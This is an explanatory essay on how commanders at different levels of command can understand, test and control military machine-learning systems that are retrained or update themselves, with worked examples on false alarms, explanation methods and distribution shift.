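# How commanders understand, predict and control military AI that learns

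## Levels of command and the ways a military system can learn

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence reports, propose plans and targets, steer vehicles and, in some weapons, pick out what to attack. Much of this software comes from machine learning. To build software that tells a tank from a tractor, for example, engineers run an algorithm over many examples instead of writing the rules themselves, and the algorithm produces a procedure that fits the examples. The procedure often works well, but nobody can read it like a checklist, and training on new examples can change it. Commanders have always relied on equipment they could not have built themselves, but it is less usual for that equipment to behave differently from one week to the next while looking the same. How much a commander can know about such a system, and do about it, depends on the commander's place in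 the chain of command and on what people mean when they say that the system "learns".

### Three levels of command

Western armies divide command into three levels. At the strategic level, political and senior military leaders set war aims, policy and the limits on force, and their decisions usually hold for months or years. At the operational level, theatre and large-formation headquarters (such as a corps, with tens of thousands of soldiers) plan campaigns and allocate forces and targets over days to months. At the tactical level, units and operators fight engagements. Their decisions may take hours, or a few seconds if a weapon is flying at them.

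The middle level is a fairly recent addition to American doctrine. LeFever (2020), in *Levels of Failure*, a paper from the US Marine Corps staff college, traces it to the 1982 edition of the US Army's operations manual, whose writers wanted a link between tactical actions and military strategic objectives. LeFever thinks the scheme has outgrown that purpose and poorly describes how tactics relate to national policy. This criticism has some merit, since a crew that shoots down an airliner by mistake takes a tactical decision with strategic results, and a minister watching a live video feed can meddle in an engagement. The levels are still useful because people at each one have different information, amounts of time and powers.

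Commander's intent and rules of engagement connect the levels of command. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants at its end, so that subordinates can improvise when the plan no longer fits. Mission command, in which a superior states the purpose and limits and leaves the method to the subordinate, depends on it. Rules of engagement set out when, where and how forces may use force. Vestner (2021), in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, describes them as a mix of military and political requirements within the bounds of law. They authorise as well as forbid, and they appear in many kinds of documents, from deployment orders to standing directives. Military lawyers usually draft them. Lower ranks generally don't get the full text, though soldiers often carry a card with a simplified version.

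Someone has to turn the rules into settings before software can follow them. Vestner suggests these might include a geographical zone outside which the system takes no action, a list of permitted tasks, time limits, permissions for or against particular targets, and a requirement to flag unexpected events. The rules may also limit the operator's own authority, so that an unforeseen case has to go up the chain of command. Intent is harder to convert than a zone, which has coordinates, because an image classifier can't compute anything from "keep the bridge open until the brigade has crossed". Vestner expects formal orders between people and AI systems to become irrelevant as development, programming and operators' inputs take over their function. If that is right, training partly replaces orders, and whoever retrains the system is in effect issuing a new order, perhaps without noticing.

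In an invented example, an air-defence battery at the tactical level guards a supply depot against drones. Its radar and cameras follow everything that flies nearby, and a trained model scores each track (the record of one object's movement) from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembles a hostile drone. The console marks any track scoring 0.8 or higher as hostile, and a crew member decides whether to fire. At the operational level, a corps headquarters pools the recordings from twenty such batteries and releases a new model to all of them every Monday. At the strategic level, the defence ministry decides where batteries may switch the system on, requires a crew member to approve every engagement, and sets the test that a new model must pass before release.

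### What training changes

Underneath, the model in the invented battery is a long calculation. A track's speed, height, radar echo and camera image go in as numbers, the software multiplies and adds them together with a great many other numbers, and a score comes out. Those other numbers are the parameters. Small image-recognition models have millions of them and the largest language models hundreds of billions or more. No engineer picks their values. At the outset they are typically random. During training the algorithm runs labelled examples through the calculation, measures how far the scores are from the right answers, and nudges every parameter slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. Then it repeats this, often millions of times. In symbols, each step is

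θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

where θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the error, ∇L for the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η for a small step size.

Officers also use "parameters" to mean the limits that people set on a mission, which causes a lot of confusion. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, for example, describes a test flight under "human-set parameters", meaning limits of this kind. A commander can read, debate and change a mission parameter, but nobody can usefully do that with a single one of the millions of parameters in an image classifier.

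In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and a scoring rule written by engineers assigns a reward to each outcome. The rule might add points for an intercepted drone and deduct points for a wasted missile. The algorithm then adjusts the software's parameters to make the actions that earned more reward more likely. Because the method doesn't need examples of the correct action, it suits problems such as steering an interceptor, where nobody could list the right move for every instant. A weapon trained this way does not necessarily keep learning in battle, because engineers can stop the process before delivery and ship the result with its parameters fixed, as with any other kind of training.

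### Four things that people call learning

Writers on military AI are often loose with the word. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, say that the systems they have in mind work through "recursive learning", a phrase that could describe almost anything with a feedback loop. A little notation helps. Write the model as

y = f(x, c; θ)

The output y depends on the present input x, the parameters θ and the context c, which is whatever else the software feeds in, such as instructions or earlier observations. People tend to say that a system has learned when the same x begins to give a different y. This can happen in three ways: the context changes, a headquarters changes the parameters, or the device changes its own parameters. In a fourth case, neither the context nor the parameters change.

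| Kind | What changes | How fast | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Nothing in the model, only the situations around it | Not until someone replaces it | Crews, if results get worse |
| Frozen model with changing context or memory | The information that accompanies each input | At once, with any new message or observation | Someone who keeps and reads a log of the inputs |
| Central retraining and reissue | The parameters, for every user together | At each release, days to months apart | Whoever compares the releases, and users if they get notice |
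| Field updating, or continual learning | The parameters, in each device separately | Minutes to days | Possibly nobody, unless the device reports its changes |

Most fielded systems are probably frozen. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, an opinion piece in Homeland Security Newswire by Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, states that most AI systems learn from fixed training data. No survey backs the claim, but it is believable because a frozen model is the easiest kind to test and needs the least computing power on board.

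A weapon that acts autonomously is not necessarily learning, though people confuse the two. Tom's Hardware describes a flight from a winter demonstration by BAE Systems Bofors in 2026, in which a loitering munition (a drone that circles in search of a target) carried software from the Swedish start-up Scaleout Systems. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most important target, flew to it and dropped an explosive, all without needing a radio link. A model with fixed parameters could have done all this. The same caution applies to the drone incidents of 2026 that writers usually cite when they warn of learning weapons. Areej discusses two of them and says they are not cases of military AI adapting to battlefield data. A frozen model can still get worse in use because the enemy and the weather change. Engineers use the term "distribution shift"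 for the gap between the training data and the data in use.

A frozen model can also behave differently from one hour to the next. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, takes in a text and continues it. If the text changes, the continuation changes, even though the parameters stay the same. Software can also save notes and feed them back in later, which engineers call memory. Radar trackers have long done a crude version of this by carrying forward their estimates of where each aircraft is and how fast it is moving. *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, by Jacobs, describes a newer form in a test by the American start-up Scout AI. After someone typed in a command phrase, a model with over 100 billion parameters turned it into a plan and passed tasks to models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and on drones, and one of the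 drones blew up an unarmed truck. The company had retrained these general-purpose models for military work beforehand, but during the test the typed phrase and the sensor readings were enough to direct the machines, and no parameter had to change. Scout AI said the system was at least a year from being ready for deployment.

Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* contrasts chatbots, which "operate within fixed parameters and await user prompts", with agentic systems, which act on their own towards a goal. This is a fair distinction about who starts the action, but an agentic system can also run on fixed parameters.

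GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* argues that the most sophisticated models will probably need outside computing power, over links that an enemy can jam, while models small enough to run on the drone have narrower abilities. On that reasoning, this sort of adaptation would matter most in headquarters, where large models that respond to long instructions and accumulated notes will be easier to use than in a drone under jamming. These models are hard to oversee because their behaviour changes while the version number stays the same, so a certificate that names the version is a poor guide to what the system will do.

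### The evidence for retraining in war

Ukraine offers the clearest evidence that companies are training military models on fresh combat data. In January, Gosselin-Malo (2026) reported in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* on the Dataroom, a secure environment where Ukrainian defence firms train and validate their algorithms. By June more than 100 companies had access, according to defence ministry information in *Development of interceptor drones*. They work with visual and thermal recordings of aerial targets, taken by different sensors, in different weather and at different times of day. One focus is intercepting the Shahed-type long-range attack drones that Russia sends against Ukraine. Among published accounts, this is about the closest to the invented battery.

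A second Ukrainian platform, Avengers Labs, holds annotated frames from real combat missions. Ukraine has also been opening its data to other countries. The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models*, drawing on Reuters, quotes the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, on millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights, in datasets that Ukraine keeps updating. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reported that British companies gained access in September 2026. According to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, up to 12 British defence firms may train models on the data, which stays inside Ukraine's protected system.

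So the pool of combat data exists, and the Ukrainian ministry also says that hundreds of systems with AI and computer vision are in use on the front line. The Ukrainian evidence establishes that models are trained on this data, but the ministry's June account does not say how often retrained models reach units or whether crews are told what has changed. Weekly releases like those in the invented example would be technically unremarkable.

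Trials show that the retraining cycle can be quick. In April 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States flew drones together at Upavon in England under AUKUS, their defence technology partnership. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) claimed several world firsts, among them "live retraining at the edge of models in flight". The "edge" means computers on or near the aircraft rather than in a distant data centre. According to Forces News' *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023), the retraining improved performance against known targets and added new ones, using tanks and other armoured vehicles on the ground for practice. It is unclear from the Australian phrase whether software on the drone changed the models by itself or engineers made the changes and sent them up. In a later trial, according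 to the UK government, an AUKUS AI team retrained the models and deployed them onto the drones, which amounts to fast central retraining with people in charge of each change.

Some articles in officers' journals propose updating models routinely. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Tactically adaptable robotic autonomous systems and artificial intelligence RASAI capability* argues for doing so between missions, on tactical timelines. The proposal has a drawback, which is that as retraining moves closer to the fighting unit, there will normally be fewer people and less time to check the result.

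### Models that update themselves in the field

In continual learning, the fielded model's own parameters keep changing, whereas a weekly release is a series of frozen models. Federated learning is one way to do this across many machines. Each device trains on the data it collects and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a server, which combines them, typically by averaging, and returns a shared model. Raw video never has to cross the network, which helps when the enemy is jamming it. Scaleout sells a system of this kind. 24 Kanal's *Шведский стартап разработал малую ИИ-модель для автономного распознавания и атаки целей дронами*, a Russian-language report, relays claims that Scaleout's algorithms can train further during a combat mission and that new sensor data can adapt a model from desert to city within a day.

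The most detailed account of a test, in Tom's Hardware, concerns the Swedish Air Force. It reports that Scaleout ran one computer at an air base, with a stable link, and another in a laboratory in Uppsala, whose link it first degraded and then cut. While offline, the Uppsala machine kept detecting objects at full frame rate and continued "active learning". When the link returned, the machine sent its backlog in a set order, starting with signals that it was working, then critical alerts, drift reports, model updates and other measurements. Anyone at the centre could not have seen that machine's model during the cut, and would have received the alerts before the model updates afterwards.

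Active learning means that software selects the examples most worth labelling, often for a person to label later, so the term alone does not show that the parameters changed while the machine was offline. The offline computer was also in a laboratory. Tom's Hardware notes that Scaleout's demonstrations, licence and funding all come before any NATO procurement order or combat deployment. Thomas (2026) similarly writes in *Synthetic and federated training* that militaries are increasingly considering real-time battlefield learning for drones.

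None of this confirms that a weapon has changed its own parameters in combat. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because an army with such a weapon would have strong reason to keep it secret, and a witness could not tell an updated model from a frozen one by watching the drone fly.

### One update, three views

Suppose the enemy facing the invented battery starts flying a drone with a plywood airframe. The current model scores it at around 0.55, well under the 0.8 mark, and several get through. Crews report the misses. The corps adds the recordings to its pool, retrains, and tests the new model on a stored set of 1,000 drone tracks and 10,000 tracks of other things. The share of drones caught rises from 88 to 95 per cent, and false alarms rise from 200 to 230, or from 2.0 to 2.3 per cent of the other tracks. Most officers would release the model on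 those figures, and the corps does so on Monday.

All 30 extra false alarms are storks. The test set contains only 60 storks. The old model flagged 2 of them and the new one flags 32, which is more than half, but the average doesn't show this.

On Tuesday the crew of a battery beside a marsh sees its console fill with hostile marks. The crew has seconds for each track and has never seen the test results. It cannot tell from the screen whether the enemy is sending more drones or the model has changed. It can look through the camera, hold fire and report. If it does this quickly, the corps may have an answer by the next release. The corps can see the pattern across twenty batteries and withdraw the model, but only if somebody there thinks to break the figures down by type of object. Annett and Giordano propose dividing oversight among designers who encode a system's basic logic, operational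 commanders who set the mission's bounds, and field supervisors who can override it. That division has blurred in the invented corps, because its headquarters does part of the designers' job when it retrains the model every week.

The ministry sees the least. Its conditions are all met: the battery is inside its permitted area, a crew member approved each shot, and the model passed its test. The rules of engagement still allow crews to engage hostile drones, and their wording has not changed since the week before. But the model determines which tracks appear on the console as hostile drones, so in practice the rule now applies to more tracks, although no one at the strategic level changed it. The ministry could have prevented this by requiring test results for each type of object or a notice to crews with every release.

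If each battery's computer instead retrained overnight on its own crew's corrections, the model at the battery by the marsh might stop misidentifying storks within days. The model at a battery next to an airfield would change in a different way. After a month the corps would have twenty different models in service and no test results for any of them.

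## What commanders at each level need to understand

The crew beside the marsh, the corps headquarters and the ministry would all have dealt better with the storks if they had understood the new model, but they needed to understand different things about it. Understanding a model can mean knowing its mechanism, which is how it turns a radar echo and a camera image into a score. It can also mean knowing its performance under given conditions, for example that it catches 95 per cent of drones by day and 70 per cent in fog, or knowing its failures, for example that it scores storks as drones.

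Commanders need to know how a system fails as well as how it performs on average, because a correct average can hide failures, as the corps's test result hid the storks. Gunning (2016) made a similar distinction in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for a new programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He wanted users to be able to say "I understand why", "I know when you succeed" and "I know when you fail".

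### Who needs which kind

The mechanism is the hardest of these to know. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with a formula that sets rent at 2.1 times the floor area, plus 0.6 times the number of bedrooms, plus 500. Anyone can see how an extra bedroom changes the rent. The pattern is harder to spot if the formula first turns area and bedrooms into two intermediate numbers and then computes the rent from those. A deep neural network may have thousands or even millions of intermediate numbers.

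Commanders can mostly do without knowledge of the model's internals. A full list of its parameters wouldn't help the crew decide whether the object above the marsh is a stork, but they would have learned from a test on a few hundred storks that the model can misidentify them. Scherrenburg's *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence* sets out what AI should offer at each level of command: quick threat assessment at the tactical level, help with supplies and troop movements at the operational level, and models of geopolitical risk at the strategic level. These are requirements for the software. What people at each level need to know about it depends on what they can decide. The crew needs to know how far to trust an alert and which objects fool the model. The corps needs error rates by type of object, and the consequences of each error, to choose a software release and allocate missiles. The ministry,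 which sets the rules of use, needs to know how performance varies with conditions and which conditions haven't been tested.

Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) seem to disagree. In *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, they argue that everyone involved, including people with no technical training, needs a basic grasp of how the technology works. But the knowledge they mean is fairly general. A trained model gives the most likely output based on its training data, and it still gives outputs for inputs unlike anything in that data, often without warning. An officer could learn this in an afternoon, and should, because it is the reason to ask about failures. Working out how a particular model scored a particular track is a job for engineers. The corps needs some engineers because it retrains the model itself and somebody has to find out why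 storks and plywood drones get similar scores.

### The same figures for the crew, the corps and the ministry

Suppose the invented battery follows 10,000 tracks in a month and 1 per cent of them are hostile. The system detects 95 per cent of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. (The false-alarm rate in the corps's test was only 2.3 per cent, but there are more birds around the depot than in the test set.) So there are 100 hostile tracks, of which the system flags 95, and 9,900 others, of which it flags 495. It raises 590 alerts, and 95 of them are right, which is 16 per cent. In general,

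share of alerts that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of tracks that are hostile, d the share of hostile tracks that the system detects, and f the share of other tracks that it wrongly flags.

This system gives an alert for 95 per cent of drones, but only about one in six of its alerts is a drone. Many people would confuse the two figures and expect an alert to be right 95 times in 100. The crew at the console needs the second figure, because it shows that an alert justifies a look through the camera but is a poor reason to fire. The crew can be fairly confident that a track without an alert is not hostile, since only 5 of those 9,410 tracks are, though one missed drone may be enough to burn down the depot.

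For the corps, the important figure is the 495 false alarms. If a crew spends one minute checking each, that takes more than eight hours a month at this battery and 165 hours across twenty like it. If crews fire a missile at one false alarm in ten, the twenty batteries together fire nearly 1,000 missiles a month at birds and friendly aircraft. The corps could raise the alert threshold from 0.8 to 0.9. If this halved the false alarms and cut the drones caught from 95 to 90, the share of correct alerts would rise to 27 per cent, but five more drones would reach the depot. Whether that is a good trade depends on the price of missiles, the value of the depot and what else is flying nearby, which the corps can judge better than the crew.

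Staff officers should also ask what a percentage is a percentage of. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection system that is right on 95 per cent of single images but has to judge each object from as many as 30 images. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error on an object with 30 images is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 per cent. The battery would have the same problem if its 5 per cent applied to each radar sweep instead of each track.

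The ministry has to consider other places and weeks. In the table, detection stays at 95 per cent and wrong flags at 5 per cent, and only the number of hostile tracks among the 10,000 changes.

| Hostile share of tracks | Drones flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |

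The number of false alarms hardly changes, but the share of alerts that are correct rises from 2 to 68 per cent. Alerts are therefore least reliable in quiet sectors, where a minister might think it safest to allow the system. The corps's test is misleading in the same way. It used 1,000 drone tracks and 10,000 others, and 950 of its 1,180 alerts were right, or 81 per cent. At the depot, fewer than a third of alerts would be right, even with the test's lower false-alarm rate. The table also overstates the system's reliability by holding the two error rates fixed, since a mass raid may well bring new drones or come in bad weather.

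### What the explanation methods show

Developers often add explanations to a model's output, in the hope that users will be able to tell good outputs from bad ones. Feature attribution gives each part of the input a share of the credit for the output. In the simplest version, called occlusion, software covers one patch of an image, runs the model again and records how far the score drops:

importance of patch i = f(x) − f(x with patch i covered)

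Doing this for every patch produces a heatmap. Two popular related methods are LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour on slight variations of the input, and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The heatmap might highlight a stork's wings, as it might a drone's. The crew would learn which part of the picture the score came from, but not whether wings like these are good evidence of a drone. The features being changed may also not be the ones people want to know about. Druce and colleagues point out that a safety engineer may want to know whether brighter clothing would have made a pedestrian visible to a camera system, but the model takes in pixels, and conclusions drawn from changing pixels can mislead people about clothes.

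Other methods work by comparison. The software may display the training examples closest to the present case, usually measuring closeness with the model's own internal numbers. For a stork, it could show four plywood drones. They would look like strong support for the wrong score, even though the software picked them using the same numbers that produced it. The software may instead offer a counterfactual, a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as a lower speed. Many such changes usually exist, and someone has to choose among them. Druce and colleagues regard automating that choice as an open research problem. They illustrate it with an old puzzle in which flowers die because nobody watered them, and people blame the gardener and not the Queen of England, although she didn't water them either.

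Engineers call a system's stated confidence calibrated if, among all the tracks it scores at 0.8, 80 per cent really are hostile. Calibration depends on the mix of tracks, so a score that is calibrated in one place may not be in another. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. In the corps's test set the starting odds that a track was hostile were 1 to 10, so the track's appearance must have multiplied them by 40. At the depot the starting odds are 1 to 99, so the same appearance gives odds of 40 to 99, or a 29 per cent chance that the track is hostile, though the console still displays 0.8. For objects unlike anything in the training data, the score may be less reliable still.

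A language model can give its reasons in full sentences, which are the easiest explanations to read, but those reasons may not be what produced its answer. Stadelmann and colleagues give an example in which someone told a model that a surgeon was a boy's father and asked how the surgeon was related to the boy. The model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, and added that the riddle plays on the assumption that surgeons are men. This explanation makes sense for a well-known riddle, but the person had asked a different question.

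### Do explanations improve decisions?

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) sets out the plausible reasoning behind DARPA's programme. Explanations should give users a better mental model, or knowledge, of the system, which should improve performance and lead to appropriate trust. About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, according to DARPA slides posted by the National Academies. Users preferred systems that gave explanations. Performance improved only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to help, and the effort of reading explanations could make people do worse. According to the slides, explanations also help more when the AI is wrong.

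In one of the more encouraging experiments, Druce and colleagues studied people with 50 to 100 hours of practice at the video game StarCraft II. Participants defended a base with two groups of five soldiers and could hand one group to an AI, which was useful in some situations and harmful in others. They played alone, then with the AI, then with the AI after studying explanations of its past games, which included a plot of its predictions of its own performance. After the explanations, they were better at telling when the AI would do well or badly, and their scores improved. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. They built the explanation system themselves, which is a reason for some caution.

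Their software had earlier failed to produce a sensible explanation for the moves of an agent they had trained to play Amidar, an old arcade game. The agent seemed to dodge enemies cleverly, but its score collapsed when they removed enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited. These tests showed that it had memorised good moves for familiar positions, so there was no general reason for the software to find.

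Early evidence from elsewhere on AI explanations was mixed. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations with people and found that such tests were still rather rare and drew little on cognitive or social science. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes the results as often inconsistent. In one experiment it covers, people working with an AI did better than the AI alone, but showing them explanations as well as the AI's confidence scores brought no significant improvement over showing the scores alone.

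Two papers from 2026 study language models. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the US Army's research laboratory, 320 people recruited online predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o in each of 20 trials. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44), but people given a neutral explanation followed the AI significantly more often than people given none. A further analysis suggested that much of this extra reliance occurred when the AI was wrong, which would count against DARPA's claim that explanations help most in those cases.

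Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that an AI's explanation made people more confident but not more accurate. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. Participants got 37.0 per cent right working alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 per cent after an explanation. Their confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, barely changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61), then rose to 3.81 with the explanation.

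In a second experiment, with 100 people, Cohen and colleagues chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six out of ten. People working alone scored 24.6 per cent. Those with AI support scored between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, with no significant difference between those who saw a bare answer, a heatmap, a written explanation or a set of probabilities. When the AI was wrong, people with written explanations found the right answer 16.2 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent for those who saw probabilities, but the groups were small and the differences across the conditions were not significant (p = 0.055).

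The next experiment used logic questions from the American law school admission test, with 80 participants and an AI that was again right 60 per cent of the time. This time, written explanations helped a great deal. Participants who had them scored 72.5 per cent, compared with 48.5 for those who saw only the AI's answer and 47.0 for those who saw probabilities. But they still corrected only 47.5 per cent of the AI's errors.

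Cohen and colleagues conclude that the form of help should suit the task. One likely reason for the difference is that readers can check an argument about a logic question line by line, while a description of abstract shapes gives them less to check. If so, a note on the battery's console that says "wings flapping" could be useful, because the crew can look through the camera, whereas "resembles known hostile profiles" would mostly make them more confident. The StarCraft result suggests that explanations could also teach crews, before a mission, when the model does well and when it doesn't. None of these participants was under attack or had to relearn a system that changed every Monday.

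### The intention gap

If explanations are this unreliable, it is fair to ask what a person's approval is worth. Maoz (2026), in *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra basata*, sull'IA è un'illusione, the Italian version of an essay for MIT Technology Review, says that human intervention in AI-based war is an illusion. Maoz, a cognitive neuroscientist, calls the problem an "intention gap". The News International's *AI warfare* and a critical reply, *Measure what the machine does not what it means*, both summarise the argument, which runs roughly like this:

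1. A person who approves an attack controls it only if they know what they are approving.
2. An advanced AI system interprets its task and does not simply carry out a list of steps.
3. Its interpretation can fit the instruction and still depart from what the commander wanted, for example by destroying the target with no regard for moral limits.
4. Nobody, including the developers, can reliably read the interpretation out of the system beforehand.
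5. So people can approve attacks without knowing what they have approved, and approval of that kind is not control.

The second premise fits systems that turn a typed order into a plan, but training can create a similar gap in the battery's model, which only scores tracks. Suppose the corps labels a recording "hostile" whenever a crew fired. The model then learns to find tracks like the ones crews fire at, which is slightly different from finding hostile drones. Crews fire at some storks because the console marks them, the recordings go into the training pool as drones, and the next model gives storks higher scores. Each approval seems to confirm the last. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warns of loops like this, in which commanders act on how well a model's outputs agree with each other and lose track of what is actually happening.

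*Measure what the machine does not what it means* accepts that such systems are opaque but denies that this makes a commander's approval meaningless. A naval officer who authorises a Tomahawk cruise missile has to know what the weapon does, under which conditions, how it fails and what rules govern its use, but she doesn't have to understand its guidance algorithm. Human decision chains are opaque too, since commanders read summaries of work by analysts and lawyers whose reasoning they never see. The reply therefore calls for extensive public tests of every component in a targeting system, with published error rates. In effect, it expects commanders to know how a system performs and fails, and leaves the study of its mechanism to researchers.

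This seems right about the mechanism, but both comparisons have limits. Officers can rely on figures for the Tomahawk as long as the missile they fire behaves like the ones engineers tested, but the figures for the battery's model go out of date with every release. A colonel can question a lieutenant, has been through similar training and can usually guess how the lieutenant will take an unclear order. Learned models make different mistakes from people, as Stadelmann and colleagues stress, so years of experience with lieutenants are a poor guide to how a model will behave.

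Knowing an error rate doesn't enable a person to judge the single case they are asked to approve. It is useful for a crew member to know that 16 per cent of alerts are right, but they still can't tell from that figure whether a particular track is a stork. The camera can show whether it is. Approving each shot therefore adds control only if the person has some evidence besides the model's output and enough time to use it. Otherwise, the effective decision is the earlier one to switch the system on.

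Both sides can cite the American strike that destroyed a primary school in Minab on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, puts the dead at more than 150, most of them children. According to the reply to Maoz, a preliminary US military investigation found that the strike relied on outdated intelligence, although open satellite images showed a sports field beside the building. The reply also states that a model helped select the target, but Keating writes that there are still questions about the part played by Maven, the Pentagon's AI command system. Analysts, lawyers and commanders all approved the strike without catching the error. If old data was the cause, they needed to know the age of the data more than how any model interpreted its task. Keating reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed it to review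 the underlying intelligence again before making recommendations.

Testing is a weaker answer to Maoz in new situations. Error rates apply only to the conditions in which they were measured, so in any other conditions a commander has to guess how the system will behave. The corps had no error rate for plywood drones before the first one flew past the battery.

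## Why behaviour in new situations is hard to predict

The plywood drone was new because of its airframe. A situation can also be new because the battery gets a different camera, moves to the coast or faces an enemy who has switched from single drones to swarms. In each case the model has to score tracks unlike the ones engineers trained and tested it on. This is called distribution shift. Some forms of it do little harm, and some are almost impossible to notice from the console.

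### How the data can change

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, defines the main forms. Let x be what the sensors record and y the correct label, such as "hostile drone".

In covariate shift, how common each input is, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. The usual example is a model that learned from daytime pictures and has to work at night. The review mentions such ordinary causes as blurred cameras, unexpected fog, and a software module that uses Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit.

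In label shift, the class frequencies P(y) change but P(x | y) stays the same. Drones, for example, become more or less common but look the same as before. Such a shift can even make alerts more reliable, as it did for the battery when hostile tracks became more common.

In concept shift, the same input comes to mean something else, so P(y | x) changes. Suppose the guards at the depot in the example fly a small commercial quadcopter, and the enemy starts using the same product. The radar echo and the image are the same as last week, but the right answer may now be "hostile".

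In practice, these forms occur together. A battery that moves to the coast faces glare off the water, more gulls and perhaps fishermen's drones. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) adds that an object's surroundings can change too. A detector may recognise a car partly by the street around it, and then do worse when the car is in a car park.

A simple calculation shows how much a shift can matter. Suppose the battery's model labels 98 per cent of familiar tracks correctly and 70 per cent of unfamiliar ones. If u is the share of tracks that are unfamiliar,

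overall accuracy = 0.98(1 − u) + 0.70u

With 5 per cent unfamiliar tracks, accuracy is 96.6 per cent. If the share rises to 40 per cent, accuracy falls to 86.8 per cent. The crew then gets 132 wrong labels in every 1,000 tracks instead of 34, although no parameter has changed and the certificate still gives the old figure. This calculation assumes that accuracy on unfamiliar tracks is known to be 70 per cent, but nobody knows that figure before those tracks arrive.

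### Measured losses

The invented figures are realistic. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) trained 35 image detectors to find small landmines lying on the ground, using realistic dummies in Italy. It then tested them on pictures from Italy and from the United States, where the terrain, the camera angles and the look of the dummies were different. All 35 did worse on the American pictures. The best detector in Italy fell from 0.908 to 0.470, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding mines and avoiding false alarms, and the share of mines it found fell from 85 to 40 per cent. Another detector fell only from 0.880 to 0.799, so an army that chose the one with the best Italian score would have chosen the wrong one for America. Larger versions of the same design often did no better. The paper also cites an earlier detector that scored 99.3 per cent on a partly withheld test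 set and 71.5 per cent on a completely withheld one.

Some apparent failures come from errors in the test data. In the original version of the American data, the labels for the two types of mine were swapped. Correcting them raised one family of detectors' average score on that data by about 25 percentage points.

Published military figures are scarcer and less precise. Air Force Times cites a 2024 Bloomberg report of Pentagon data, according to which the Maven system identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. Nordot's account of the same report says the object was a tank and the bad weather was snow. Analysts presumably do worse in snow too, so the training data may not explain the whole drop. The figures are also old, and the present system may do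 better.

### Why confidence can stay high

A fall in accuracy would be less dangerous if the model's confidence fell with it. Often it doesn't, and a small example shows why. Suppose an early version of the battery's model used only a track's speed in metres per second, and training produced this formula:

z = 0.2 × (speed − 20)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The training data contained birds flying at around 10 metres per second, which the model scores 0.12, and drones at around 30, which it scores 0.88. It contained no light aircraft, yet the model gives one flying at 60 metres per second a score of 0.9997, higher than the drones it learned from. The score depends on how far a track lies on the drone side of a line between birds and drones, and a track can be far from that line because it is far from everything in the training data. Neural networks use much more complicated formulas, but many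 end in a similar step, and training corrects their scores only on the training examples.

Something similar seems to have happened in a US Air Force test. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target-recognition program in remarks reported by Defense One in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle, then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time and, in Simpson's words, "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data. His account is an official's summary with no published method behind it, and because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together,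 we can't tell from it which change caused the errors. Still, an officer who used the program's confidence to decide which results to check would have had little reason to check the ones that were wrong.

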